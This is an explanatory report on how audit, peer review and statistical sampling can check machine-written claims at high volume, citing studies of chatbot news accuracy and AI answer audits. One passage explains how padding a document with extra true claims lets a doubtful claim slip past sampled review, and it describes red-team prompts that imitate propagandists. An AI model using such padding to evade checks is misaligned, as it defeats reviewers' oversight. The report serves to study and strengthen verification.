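# Audit, Peer Review and Social Accountability for Machine-Generated Claims at High Volume

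## How claims made by people are checked, and what changes when machines write them

Societies check what people assert mainly through audit, peer review, social accountability and public scrutiny. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and asserting it means presenting it as true. People check only some claims, make the consequences of error serious enough that authors take care, and therefore trust the great majority that nobody checked. All four methods developed around human authors. Large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text, now produce claims far faster than people can examine them. A claim is machine-generated if its wording and content came from such a model, whether or not a person read it before release, and often nobody did.

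### Four ways of checking

In an audit, someone other than the producer of a set of claims or records checks a sample of them against a stated standard. In the yearly audit of a company's accounts, for example, an outside accountant samples entries from the ledger after the books close, asks for the invoice or bank record behind each, and compares them with the accounting rules. The auditor sees evidence that the public never sees, but only for the entries in the sample. If too many entries fail, the auditor withholds a clean opinion, and lenders and investors notice.

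In peer review, experts in a field judge a work before or after it is published. For example, a biologist sends a manuscript to a journal, and the editor passes it to two or three other biologists, who have a few weeks to read it. They see the text, the figures and sometimes the data, but they do not visit the laboratory and rarely repeat an experiment. If the argument does not convince them, the editor rejects the paper or asks for changes.

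Social accountability means that others can question an identifiable party, think less of it or penalise it for what it asserted. It acts on the author more than on the text. Suppose an engineer signs the load calculation for a bridge. Perhaps nobody rechecks her arithmetic, but if the bridge cracks, investigators will ask her to explain the numbers and a licensing board can end her career. Accountability has most of its effect when she signs, because knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), a paper on the social claims of machine-learning researchers, draws on the public administration scholar Mark Bovens for the elements of such a relationship: someone asks questions and passes judgement, and the party at fault addresses the harm and faces consequences.

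In public scrutiny, readers and volunteers find and correct errors after publication. For example, a reader of an online encyclopedia notices that an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, looks the treaty up and edits the page. She has only the published text and whatever else she can find. Nobody assigned her to check the article, and an error on a page with few readers can go uncorrected for years.

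These methods depend on one another. Reviewers can take a table of results on trust partly because an author who invents one risks losing a career. When a change weakens one method, checking therefore depends more on the others.

### What the methods relied on

Checkers never had to look at everything, because several background conditions reduced their work. One was the effort needed to produce a claim. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a position paper on scientific publishing, Ma (2026) describes the effort of producing a plausible paper as a rough filter on which all the official filters depended. Writing one took expertise and months of work, so most of the weak papers that people might have written never reached an editor.

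Readers also looked for signs of effort in the text, since polished, well-aimed prose was some evidence that its author was competent. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this on Freelancer.com, where programmers send short written proposals to employers. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 cut in the asking price, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was worth paying for because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it stopped predicting completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. The paper observed these changes directly, then used a model estimated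 on earlier data to simulate a complete breakdown, in which proposals carry no information. In that simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, extends the point from employers to institutions in general. Courts, journals and licensing bodies produce judgements that others accept, and they have long relied on competent-looking output as a sign of competence. AI reduces the effort of looking competent faster than the effort of verifying anything, so that sign becomes less reliable. On his account, peer review then continues visibly, with reviewers filing reports and journals printing papers, but publication becomes weaker and weaker evidence that a result is true. He adds that a community will tolerate only so much delegated machine judgement before it stops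 treating an institution's decisions as authoritative. The piece is an opinion essay and reports no measurements. Its argument fits editors who skim fifty manuscripts and send ten to reviewers, and many admissions offices, because they do judge by surface. It fits auditors less well when they check a company's balance by asking its bank to confirm it, because that check doesn't depend on how well the company writes.

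An author could also explain a claim and face consequences if it was wrong. There may be nobody who knows why a machine-generated claim is in the text, and people dispute whether a machine can assert anything at all.

Different authors made different mistakes, so a reader who compared two independent accounts had a fair chance of noticing where one was wrong. Language models reduce that chance, because one model may write thousands of documents and separate models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This agreement was higher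 among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Shared errors make majority votes among models less reliable. In the tests for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. Random choice is too low a baseline for judging how unusual this agreement on wrong answers is, since people also tend to choose the same tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do, but this may not hold for factual errors.

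### Coverage

How much volume matters follows from simple arithmetic. Let H be the hours that checkers have in some period, *a* the hours that one claim takes, and N the number of claims produced. The checkers can examine H/*a* claims, which is their checking capacity. Coverage is the share of all claims produced that someone actually checks:

coverage = H / (*a*N), capped at 1

Suppose ten people have 400 hours a week between them and need 15 minutes to check each claim. They can check 1,600 claims a week. If 2,000 claims arrive that week, they can cover 80% of them. If 200,000 arrive, they can cover 0.8%. To cover 80% of the larger number, the team would need 40,000 hours a week, or about a thousand people, or would have to check each claim in nine seconds. Ma makes the same point, that filtering lasts only while the effort of verifying one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays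 within what the community can supply.

In some settings, the share of claims that people checked was already low before machines wrote any. For *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewers, annotators listed every separately checkable claim in 60 research papers and found 7,300, or about 120 a paper. Spending 15 minutes on each claim would take 30 hours a paper. Students with reviewing experience, working unaided, spent 95.6 minutes on a paper, or less than a minute per claim. In a separate exercise, the students listed claims themselves and marked 53.6% of them as unverified.

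The formula is crude because it treats all claims as equally important and counts careless checks the same as careful ones. N also includes everything a machine produces, much of which answers one person's question and then disappears. Coverage of the claims that people act on could be much higher than H/(*a*N) if checkers can tell in advance which claims those are.

### Which cost falls faster

A fall in *a* would offset a rise in N, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the economic case that *a* will not fall fast enough. In its model, the cost of having a machine do a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it drops as either one grows. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the true outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. That delay ranges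 from milliseconds, when a compiler rejects faulty code, to years, when a fund backs a young company. Experienced people can foresee an outcome without waiting for it, but they charge more, and their wages may rise faster than their speed.

The result is a gap between the tasks that machines can do cheaply and those that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen. A firm gains by releasing unverified work that falls in the gap, because others bear part of the loss when it fails. The supply of checkers may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and firms that automate junior work train fewer experts.

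In the model Catalini and colleagues use, computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but does not enter the cost of verifying it, so the widening gap between the two is close to being an assumption. The gap is also partly a matter of definition, because they count a check as machine work rather than verification once it becomes mechanical, as a software test is. They accept that better inspection tools could shorten the delay, and they warn that a machine checker may miss the same errors as the machine author. Their argument is persuasive where the truth comes out slowly, but much less so where a test can settle the matter in seconds.

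*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write false or misleading news articles and an AI agent with web search check them. On average, writing an article cost 1.45 US cents and checking it cost 17.86 cents, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writer to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly all of that spread came from the price of writing, because a check cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. A check at that price also costs far less than an hour of a journalist's time, so both writing and checking have become cheaper. At these average prices, $1,000 buys roughly 5,600 checks, whatever their quality, or 69,000 false or misleading articles.

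The best evidence that AI lowers *a* for human checkers comes from the reviewing tool. With its report, students in the trial by Yue and colleagues took 24.8 minutes per paper instead of 95.6, and found 9.4 problems instead of 5.6. The trial was small, with 36 papers and ten students, and the times exclude how long the software took to prepare its report. Taken at face value, the result is a reduction in *a* by a factor of 3.9. With H fixed, coverage holds steady only if *a* falls by the same factor by which N rises. This reduction would therefore fully offset a doubling or tripling of volume, but in the example above, where volume rose a hundredfold, it would lift coverage only from 0.8% to about 3%.

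Making claims easier to write does not by itself make them easier to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but reported saving no significant time, because they were accountable for the reports and still had to verify all of them.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will close the gap, for two reasons. The first, which seems right, is that careless authors and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. The second is that improved checking must be applied paper by paper and is harder to run in parallel than writing. This is less convincing for checks that software can do alone, since checking software can run in as many copies as writing software, but it holds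 for the part of checking that still needs a person. Formal mathematics shows how hard it can be to remove that need. A program can now verify every step of a suitably written proof at almost no cost, but as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out, someone still has to read the formal statement and certify that it expresses the question people meant to ask, and no one currently has that job.

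### Speed, scale and verifiability

High volume raises separate problems that are easy to confuse. One is speed, meaning whether a checker finds an error before somebody uses the claim. Suppose the team of ten skips nothing and checks claims in order of arrival. At 2,000 claims a week, the queue grows by 400 a week, and after ten weeks a new claim waits two and a half weeks. At 200,000 a week, the queue is 124 weeks long by the end of the first week. The team will eventually check every claim, but most of the checks will come too late to matter.

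Scale is the share that gets checked, which is coverage. More hours or cheaper checks raise it.

Verifiability is whether a checker can settle a claim at all. More time does not always help, because verifiability also depends on the checker's skill and the available evidence. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little competence where an easy, bounded check exists but full competence where none does, and that people most want AI's help with work that has no such check. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* that to verify a statistic in a news article, a reader has to connect it to the dataset behind it. A reader who cannot get the dataset may be unable to verify the statistic, however much time she has.

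How a system records its work can greatly change the share of claims that an audit cannot settle. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an audit with a fixed budget could not settle 7.2% of the claim records from one AI research system, XCIENTIST, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems tested. A longer review then settled many of the open records. Of XCIENTIST's 26, it found that 22 were supported and one had drifted from its evidence, while three stayed open. For the other systems, between 14.3% and 31.4% had drifted. So "unverifiable" often meant that the audit had run out of budget, and a fair number of the unsettled records contained real errors.

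Some claims remain unsettled even after careful examination. Annotators working for Yue and colleagues checked every claim in the 60 papers, but could not settle 1,900 of the 7,300, about a quarter, on the evidence they had.

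## What a sample of checked claims shows about the rest

When coverage is below 1, people have to infer what the unchecked claims are like from the checked ones. Manufacturers of telephone parts faced the same problem in the 1920s, and the statistical methods they developed also apply to text, within limits.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Acceptance sampling means inspecting part of a batch of goods to decide whether to accept the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains the need for it with the example of bullets tested by the American military in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so testing every bullet would have left none to fire, but without any testing, soldiers might have discovered the duds in battle.

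The method comes from Dodge and Romig at the Bell System, the American telephone company. Their paper *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) aimed to protect the buyer from defective material with as little inspection as possible. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and counts the defects. If the count is within a set limit, she accepts the lot. Otherwise, someone inspects every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones.

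The sample size depends on the worst share of defects the buyer will tolerate and the risk she will take of accepting a lot that bad. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, consider a lot of 1,000 pieces with a limit of 3% and a risk of 10%. The inspector can check 75 pieces and allow no defects, check 125 and allow one, or check 170 and allow two. All three plans protect the buyer equally well but differ in how often they reject a good lot. If the factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%, the 75-piece plan rejects 29% of lots, and inspectors examine an average of 340 pieces per lot. The 170-piece plan rejects 4% and requires only 205. Drawing a second sample when the first gives a borderline result generally saves more than 10% of the work and sometimes as much as half.

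A buyer who takes a steady flow of lots may care only about their average quality. In one plan for such buyers, inspectors check 145 pieces in each lot of 1,000 and allow one defect. The average share of defects in what they let through never rises above 0.5%, even if the factory's work gets much worse. This is because more lots fail, and the inspectors check every piece in those. The plan therefore needs enough inspectors to go through the failed lots, and there are too few checkers to do the same for machine-written text at high volume. They could reject failed batches instead. Dodge and Romig found that rejection raised a factory's costs, which pushed it to find the cause of the defects. A language model can rewrite a rejected document for almost no money, so rejection puts less pressure on its operator.

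In the tables, the sample size hardly grows with the lot size. With a limit of 1% and a factory that makes almost no defects, the inspector checks 205 pieces from a lot of 1,000 and 230 from a lot of 10,000. This works because the limit is a percentage. At the limit, the smaller lot contains 10 defects and the larger one 100, so samples of similar size have about the same chance of including a defect. Readers of a document often need a stricter limit, because a single invented precedent can ruin a legal brief. If two bad items are too many whatever the size of the lot, the sample has to grow with the lot.

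### What a pass is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out this stricter case for a machine-written document with n claims. The document is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with f false ones (a claim that the evidence does not support counts as false). A reviewer checks b randomly chosen claims without error and passes the document if all b are true. A reliable document always passes, while an unreliable one passes only if the sample includes none of the false claims.

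Counting gives the probability of that. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n, all equally likely, and C(n − f, b) of them include only true claims. An unreliable document therefore passes with probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Following the reviewer's choices one at a time gives the same number. Suppose two of ten claims are false and she checks five. Her first choice is true with probability 8/10, her second with probability 7/9, and the next three with probabilities 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6. Multiplying these gives 0.22, the probability that all five are true.

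A reader wants to know how likely the document is to be reliable, given that it passed. This is the predictive value of a pass. It depends on p, the probability that the document was reliable before anyone checked it. Of all documents, a share p are reliable and pass, and a share (1 − p)q are unreliable and pass anyway. So

predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, each makes ten claims. Half the documents are reliable, and the other half contain two false claims each. An auditor checks five randomly chosen claims per document and passes the document if none of the five is false. All 500 reliable documents pass, and so do 111 unreliable ones, so 82% of the 611 that pass are reliable. If each document instead makes 80 claims, with the same number of false claims and checks, 439 unreliable documents pass. Only 53% of the 939 that pass are then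 reliable, barely more than the 50% before checking.

The table extends this example, with two false claims in each unreliable document and p = 0.5. The first three columns of results are for five checks.

| Claims in document | Share checked | Unreliable documents that pass | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
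| 20 | 25% | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Adding true claims makes it easier for an unreliable document to pass. At each step, the reviewer's chance of picking a true claim is 1 − f/(claims not yet picked), which rises towards 1 as the document gets longer. A pass also becomes less informative, because reliable documents always pass and unreliable ones now nearly always do too. A pass multiplies the odds that a document is reliable by 1/q, which is 4.5 for ten claims and only 1.14 for 80. If a document comes from a trusted source, with p = 0.9, passing at 80 claims raises the probability that it is reliable only to 0.91.

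A model that gives long, mostly correct answers pads a document in this way without anyone intending it. But someone who wants to get a doubtful claim past a reviewer can also do it on purpose, with very little effort, by asking the model for forty more true claims.

Suppose accepting a reliable document brings a gain V and accepting an unreliable one brings a loss L. Accepting a document that passes is then worthwhile only when the predictive value of a pass is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, five clean checks are enough to accept the ten-claim document in the table, but not the 20-claim one.

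Keeping the value at 0.8 takes 5 checks for 10 claims and 40 for 80, half the document in both cases. With two false claims, the chance q of missing both is close to the square of the unchecked share, so the reviewer must check about half the claims to bring q down to a quarter, whatever the document's length. Bańka and Chudziak also give an approximation, b ≈ (n/f) ln(1/q), in which the number of checks again grows in proportion to length. It is accurate only when the reviewer checks a small part of the document, and for 80 claims it gives 55 checks instead of 40.

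These budgets far exceed what reviewers usually spend. For a paper with 120 checkable claims, about the average in *FactReview*, a reviewer would need 60 checks to reach 0.8 if unreliable papers had two false claims each. At 15 minutes a claim, those checks would take 15 hours.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the amount of checking with the document's length or limiting that length. A limit saves work if it makes the author leave claims out. Splitting an 80-claim report into eight reports of ten claims saves nothing, because eight reports at five checks each still need 40 checks.

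### Tests with labelled claims

Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them. The evidence is text in FEVER and both text and tables in FEVEROUS. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents from the labelled claims and simulated 20 random audits of each.

On FEVEROUS, with two false claims and five checks, lengthening the documents from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22% to 88%. The predictive value of a pass fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The results on FEVER were almost identical. With five false claims instead of two, the same lengthening reduced the value from 0.997 to 0.58. More checks helped only modestly. For 80-claim documents with five false claims, going from three checks to ten raised the value from 0.55 to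 0.67.

It is unsurprising that the results matched the formula. The labels stood in for a perfect reviewer and a program picked the claims at random, so the wording and subject of a claim could not affect whether a document passed. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but offers no evidence about how errors are distributed in documents that models actually write.

The result depends heavily on that distribution. When Bańka and Chudziak made one claim in five false, so that errors grew with length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. It would level off at about 0.75 for longer documents, because five random checks would still all be true about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The steep decline in the table requires the number of errors to stay small as the document grows. This fits a long, careful report with one bad source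 better than the output of a model that makes mistakes at a steady rate.

If a model does make mistakes at a steady rate, the assumption that p stays at 0.5 also fails, because a longer document has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each claim is false with probability 1%, independently of the others. Then 90% of ten-claim documents are entirely true, but only 45% of 80-claim documents are. Checking five claims in an 80-claim document and finding them all true raises the probability that the whole document is true from 45% to 47%, only because those five are no longer in doubt. The other 75 are as doubtful as before. A sample is evidence about the unchecked claims only if some common cause, such as a careless source or a bad prompt, makes an error in one claim a sign of errors in others. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, the division into reliable and unreliable documents serves as the common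 cause.

Assuming a perfect reviewer is also generous. If a reviewer recognises a false claim only 70% of the time, the predictive value of a pass in the example with ten claims and five checks drops from 0.82 to 0.71, and checking all ten claims raises it only to 0.92. Assuming that claims are chosen at random, by contrast, could make the model too pessimistic, because a reviewer with a good sense of which claims are doubtful will catch more false ones than a random sample would. A reviewer who checks whatever is easiest to look up may catch fewer. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge these limits, and also that some false claims matter much more than others.

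### The error rate of a stream

The people who run a search engine or a news service may need to know what share of their system's claims is false. The number of claims they need to check hardly depends on how many the system writes. If a share e of all claims is false, 300 claims picked at random are all true with probability (1 − e) to the power 300. At e = 1%, this is just under 5%. So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 random claims can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, if a random sample of m claims contains no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three.

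The size of the stream makes almost no difference to this bound, which is 0.98% for a stream of ten thousand claims and 0.99% for one of ten million. At 15 minutes a claim, the 300 checks take 75 hours, about a day's work for a team of ten. Checking all ten million would take 2.5 million hours.

But 1% of ten million is 100,000 false claims, and the auditor has not identified any of them. The estimate helps with decisions about the system, such as whether to release it, how strongly to warn its users, or which of two models to buy. It also gives a reviewer a reasonable starting value of p for a new document. A reader cannot use it to determine whether a particular sentence is true. Dodge and Romig similarly separated estimating from deciding. They used the count of defects only to decide what to do with the lot, not to estimate its quality.

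### What breaks the estimate

A widely read estimate of this kind concerns Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, reports that the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October and again in February. Oumi judged 85% of the answers accurate the first time and 91% the second. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article concludes that tens of millions of wrong answers appear every hour. The arithmetic works if most searches bring up an AI Overview, since 9% of all searches would be about 51 million an hour.

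With so many searches, chance alone would move the 91% by less than one percentage point either way. Auditors call this uncertainty sampling risk. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, distinguishes it from non-sampling risk, which covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion. Most of the doubt about Oumi's figure is non-sampling risk, which a larger sample would not reduce.

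Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI built, rather than from real searches. Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Google has an obvious interest in objecting, but its point about resemblance is sound. The rule of three and the usual margins of error apply only if every claim in the stream had a known chance of selection. Oumi's test measures accuracy on the benchmark questions, and real searches may be easier or harder.

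The stream also changed between the two tests. In October, Google was using its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and by February it had moved to Gemini 3. Even with one model, the same query can produce a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later. Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to put pieces in the same lot only if the factory had made them under essentially the same conditions. For machine-generated text, this means an estimate may no longer hold once someone replaces the model or edits its prompts.

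Then there is the checker. Oumi used its own AI system to judge the answers, and that system can be wrong. If a checker catches a share s of false claims and wrongly flags a share r of true ones, the share it flags is

flagged = s*e* + r(1 − *e*)

Suppose 1% of claims are false, and the checker catches 70% of them but also flags 2% of the true ones. It then flags 2.7% of all claims, nearly three times the real error rate, and about three quarters of the flagged claims are true. An auditor who knows the catch rate s and the false-flag rate r can calculate the real error rate, e = (flagged − r)/(s − r). To learn s and r, she needs people to recheck some claims the checker passed and some it flagged. If the checker and the writer have correlated errors, the checker will be least likely to catch the mistakes that the writer tends to make. Medicine has a similar problem when a trial reports no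 cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked before applying the rule of three to such a trial.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. Oumi recorded whether the websites that an answer linked to fully supported it. Among the accurate answers, the share without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both accurate and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose. Under IAASA's standard, auditors should be clear about what counts as a misstatement when they design the sample, and should treat an item as wrong if they cannot check it by any suitable procedure, for example because the documents are lost. By that rule, the 1,900 claims that *FactReview*'s annotators could not settle would give those 60 papers an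 error rate of at least 26%. This rule is harsh on authors, but it removes the advantage of writing claims that nobody can check.

Errors also come in clusters, because one faulty prompt can put similar mistakes into thousands of documents. The estimate still holds if the auditor picks every claim separately from the whole stream. But she will often save time by picking some documents and checking several claims in each. Suppose her 300 claims come from 30 documents. In the extreme case where each document's claims are either all true or all false, she has made only 30 independent observations. If she finds no errors, she can then put the error rate below about 10%, instead of 1%.

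Clusters can also make errors easier to find. When several errors share a feature, such as a product line or a period of time, the auditor may, under IAASA's standard, extend the checks to every item with that feature. For machine-written text, the feature might be a prompt template or a database that the model misreads. The standard requires a high degree of certainty before an auditor dismisses an error as a one-off.

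Finally, the average error rate can be low even when a few of the errors are grave. If one claim in a million gives a lethal dose of a drug, a stream of ten million contains about ten such claims, and a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including any. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million checks that find no such claim. Dodge and Romig did not propose sampling for characteristics vital to a product when inspectors can examine every piece.

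Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution to this problem for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a hazardous chemical. A model may behave well in a small trial and still give such help somewhere among billions of requests. They study the probability that each test request produces the behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Rare false claims might follow the same pattern, but this would need to be tested separately because their forecasts were about harmful behaviour.

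### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling reduces some of these problems. The auditor divides the stream into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The groups could be based on subject, language, model version or the harm an error would do. Financial auditors often group items by value so they can put more effort into the large ones.

Sampling groups separately can give a small but dangerous group enough checks. Suppose 2% of ten million claims are about medical doses. A simple random sample of 300 would include about six dose claims. If all six were true, the error rate for doses could still be as high as 39%. With 150 checks on doses and 150 on everything else, finding no errors would put the error rate in each group below about 2%. The auditor would know much more about the 200,000 dose claims and somewhat less about the rest, for which an error-free simple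 random sample would have given a bound of about 1%. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to groups of patients in this way, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives age and sex as examples.

The other benefit is precision. Claims within a well-chosen group have more similar error rates than claims in the whole stream, so a smaller sample can give an equally good estimate. Suppose a tenth of the claims are false 40% of the time and the rest are false 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 4.9%. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims estimates this rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who instead takes 350 of the 1,000 from the error-prone tenth, and weights each group by its share of the stream, estimates it to within about 0.9 points. She could match the simple sample's precision with about 410 checks. The reduction is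 large because the two groups have very different error rates, and it disappears if the rates are alike.

Under IAASA's standard, results from a sample of one group apply only to that group. If 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value, an auditor who samples only those items needs other evidence about the remaining 10%. Similarly, checks on a model's medical answers provide no evidence about its legal answers, and answers from a new version of the model need a separate sample.

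The auditor can group claims only by features she knows in advance, such as the subject or the model version. She also has to guess each group's error rate to divide the checks well. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as she weights the groups correctly. Dodge and Romig found the same with their tables: a poor guess at the factory's usual defect rate led to extra inspection but left the buyer just as well protected.

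## How often to audit a system that never stops producing claims

An auditor's sample describes a stream of claims at the time of sampling. If a fault begins the next day, people receive wrong answers until a later audit finds it, so the time between audits matters as well as the sample size.

### The delay in periodic audit

Suppose a fault enters a system at a random moment, perhaps because the operator edited a prompt, and audits come every T days. The next audit is then T/2 days away on average. If each audit finds the fault with probability d, independently of the others, finding it takes 1/d audits on average, so the fault survives a further 1/d − 1 intervals after the first audit. Adding the two waits gives the average time that it runs:

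T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If a system gives a million answers a day and a fault affects 1% of them, it produces 10,000 faulty answers a day. If every audit finds the fault (d = 1), the fault lasts 45 days on average under a quarterly audit and produces 450,000 faulty answers. Under a daily audit, it produces 5,000. If each audit has only a 50% chance of finding the fault (d = 0.5), both totals triple, to 1.35 million and 15,000.

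The formula also helps an auditor decide how to spread a fixed number of checks. If she does 300 checks on one day each quarter, she has a 95% chance of hitting at least one faulty answer, and the fault runs for about 50 days on average before she finds it. If she does three or four a day instead, each day's chance is about 3%, but the average falls to 30 days. This assumes she recognises the fault from a single bad answer. In a system that always makes some mistakes, she would have to pool several weeks of checks to notice that the error rate had risen.

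Shortening T does not help if no audit covers the subject where the fault occurs. Audits that cover only American news will never find a fault in answers about Turkish pension law, because d is zero each time. The formula also covers only the discovery of a fault, not its repair.

An audit may be out of date by the time people read it. Even if the operator doesn't change the model or prompt, the websites the system searches keep changing.

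### Periodic audits of AI answers

The largest audits of news answers come from broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, rate more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20%. Because the 45% also counts problems such as poor sourcing, it is not a rate of false answers, although readers could easily mistake it for one. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

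The October 2025 study was the second round, after a BBC study in February 2025, and it showed some improvement. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication in January 2026 gave similar results. But when the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for audiences and lobby regulators about them.

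NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has repeated its audit far more often. IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* describes the original method, in which staff put 30 prompts to each of ten chatbots. Some prompts are neutral questions about a false story in the news, some assume the story is true, and some imitate a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. An answer fails if it repeats the story, even while urging caution, or if it neither recognises nor refutes it.

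| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Gave no real answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

(The refuted shares for the two August editions are what remains after subtracting the other columns from 100%.)

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and concludes that the chatbots got worse. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had previously declined but also exposed them to unreliable sites. The same data look better if non-answers also count as failures, as they do in the July edition of NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). By that measure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. Which measure is better depends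 on how much worse it is to mislead a reader than to tell her nothing, and it is much worse for someone deciding whether to take a medicine.

The results also jump from month to month. The failure rate, with non-answers included, was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. The likelier explanation is that some false stories are harder to refute than others, though the chatbots may have improved and then got worse. The 2026 editions use only ten stories each, so many answers concern the same story and carry less information than the same number of independent answers would. Results for a single chatbot are even less reliable. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity went from no false answers in August 2024 to 46% a year later, and that NewsGuard's report did not explain why. At 30 prompts per chatbot, 46% is about 14 answers.

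NewsGuard has since moved from monthly to quarterly editions, which triples T. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May and offers that report to readers who register.

The choice of prompts is this audit's main weakness as a measure of what ordinary users get. Every question concerns a known falsehood, and a propagandist who asks for a false article and receives one has not been misled. Google made a related complaint about NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Google called such queries "rare" and objected that many answers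 marked as failures gave useful context and links. Such queries are rare in ordinary use, but a test of resistance to propaganda has to include them.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines for comparison. Chatbots refuted the false story about three quarters of the time. Search engines returned only false information among the relevant links on the first page more often than chatbots left the story entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Without such a baseline, readers cannot tell from a failure rate whether they would be better off looking elsewhere.

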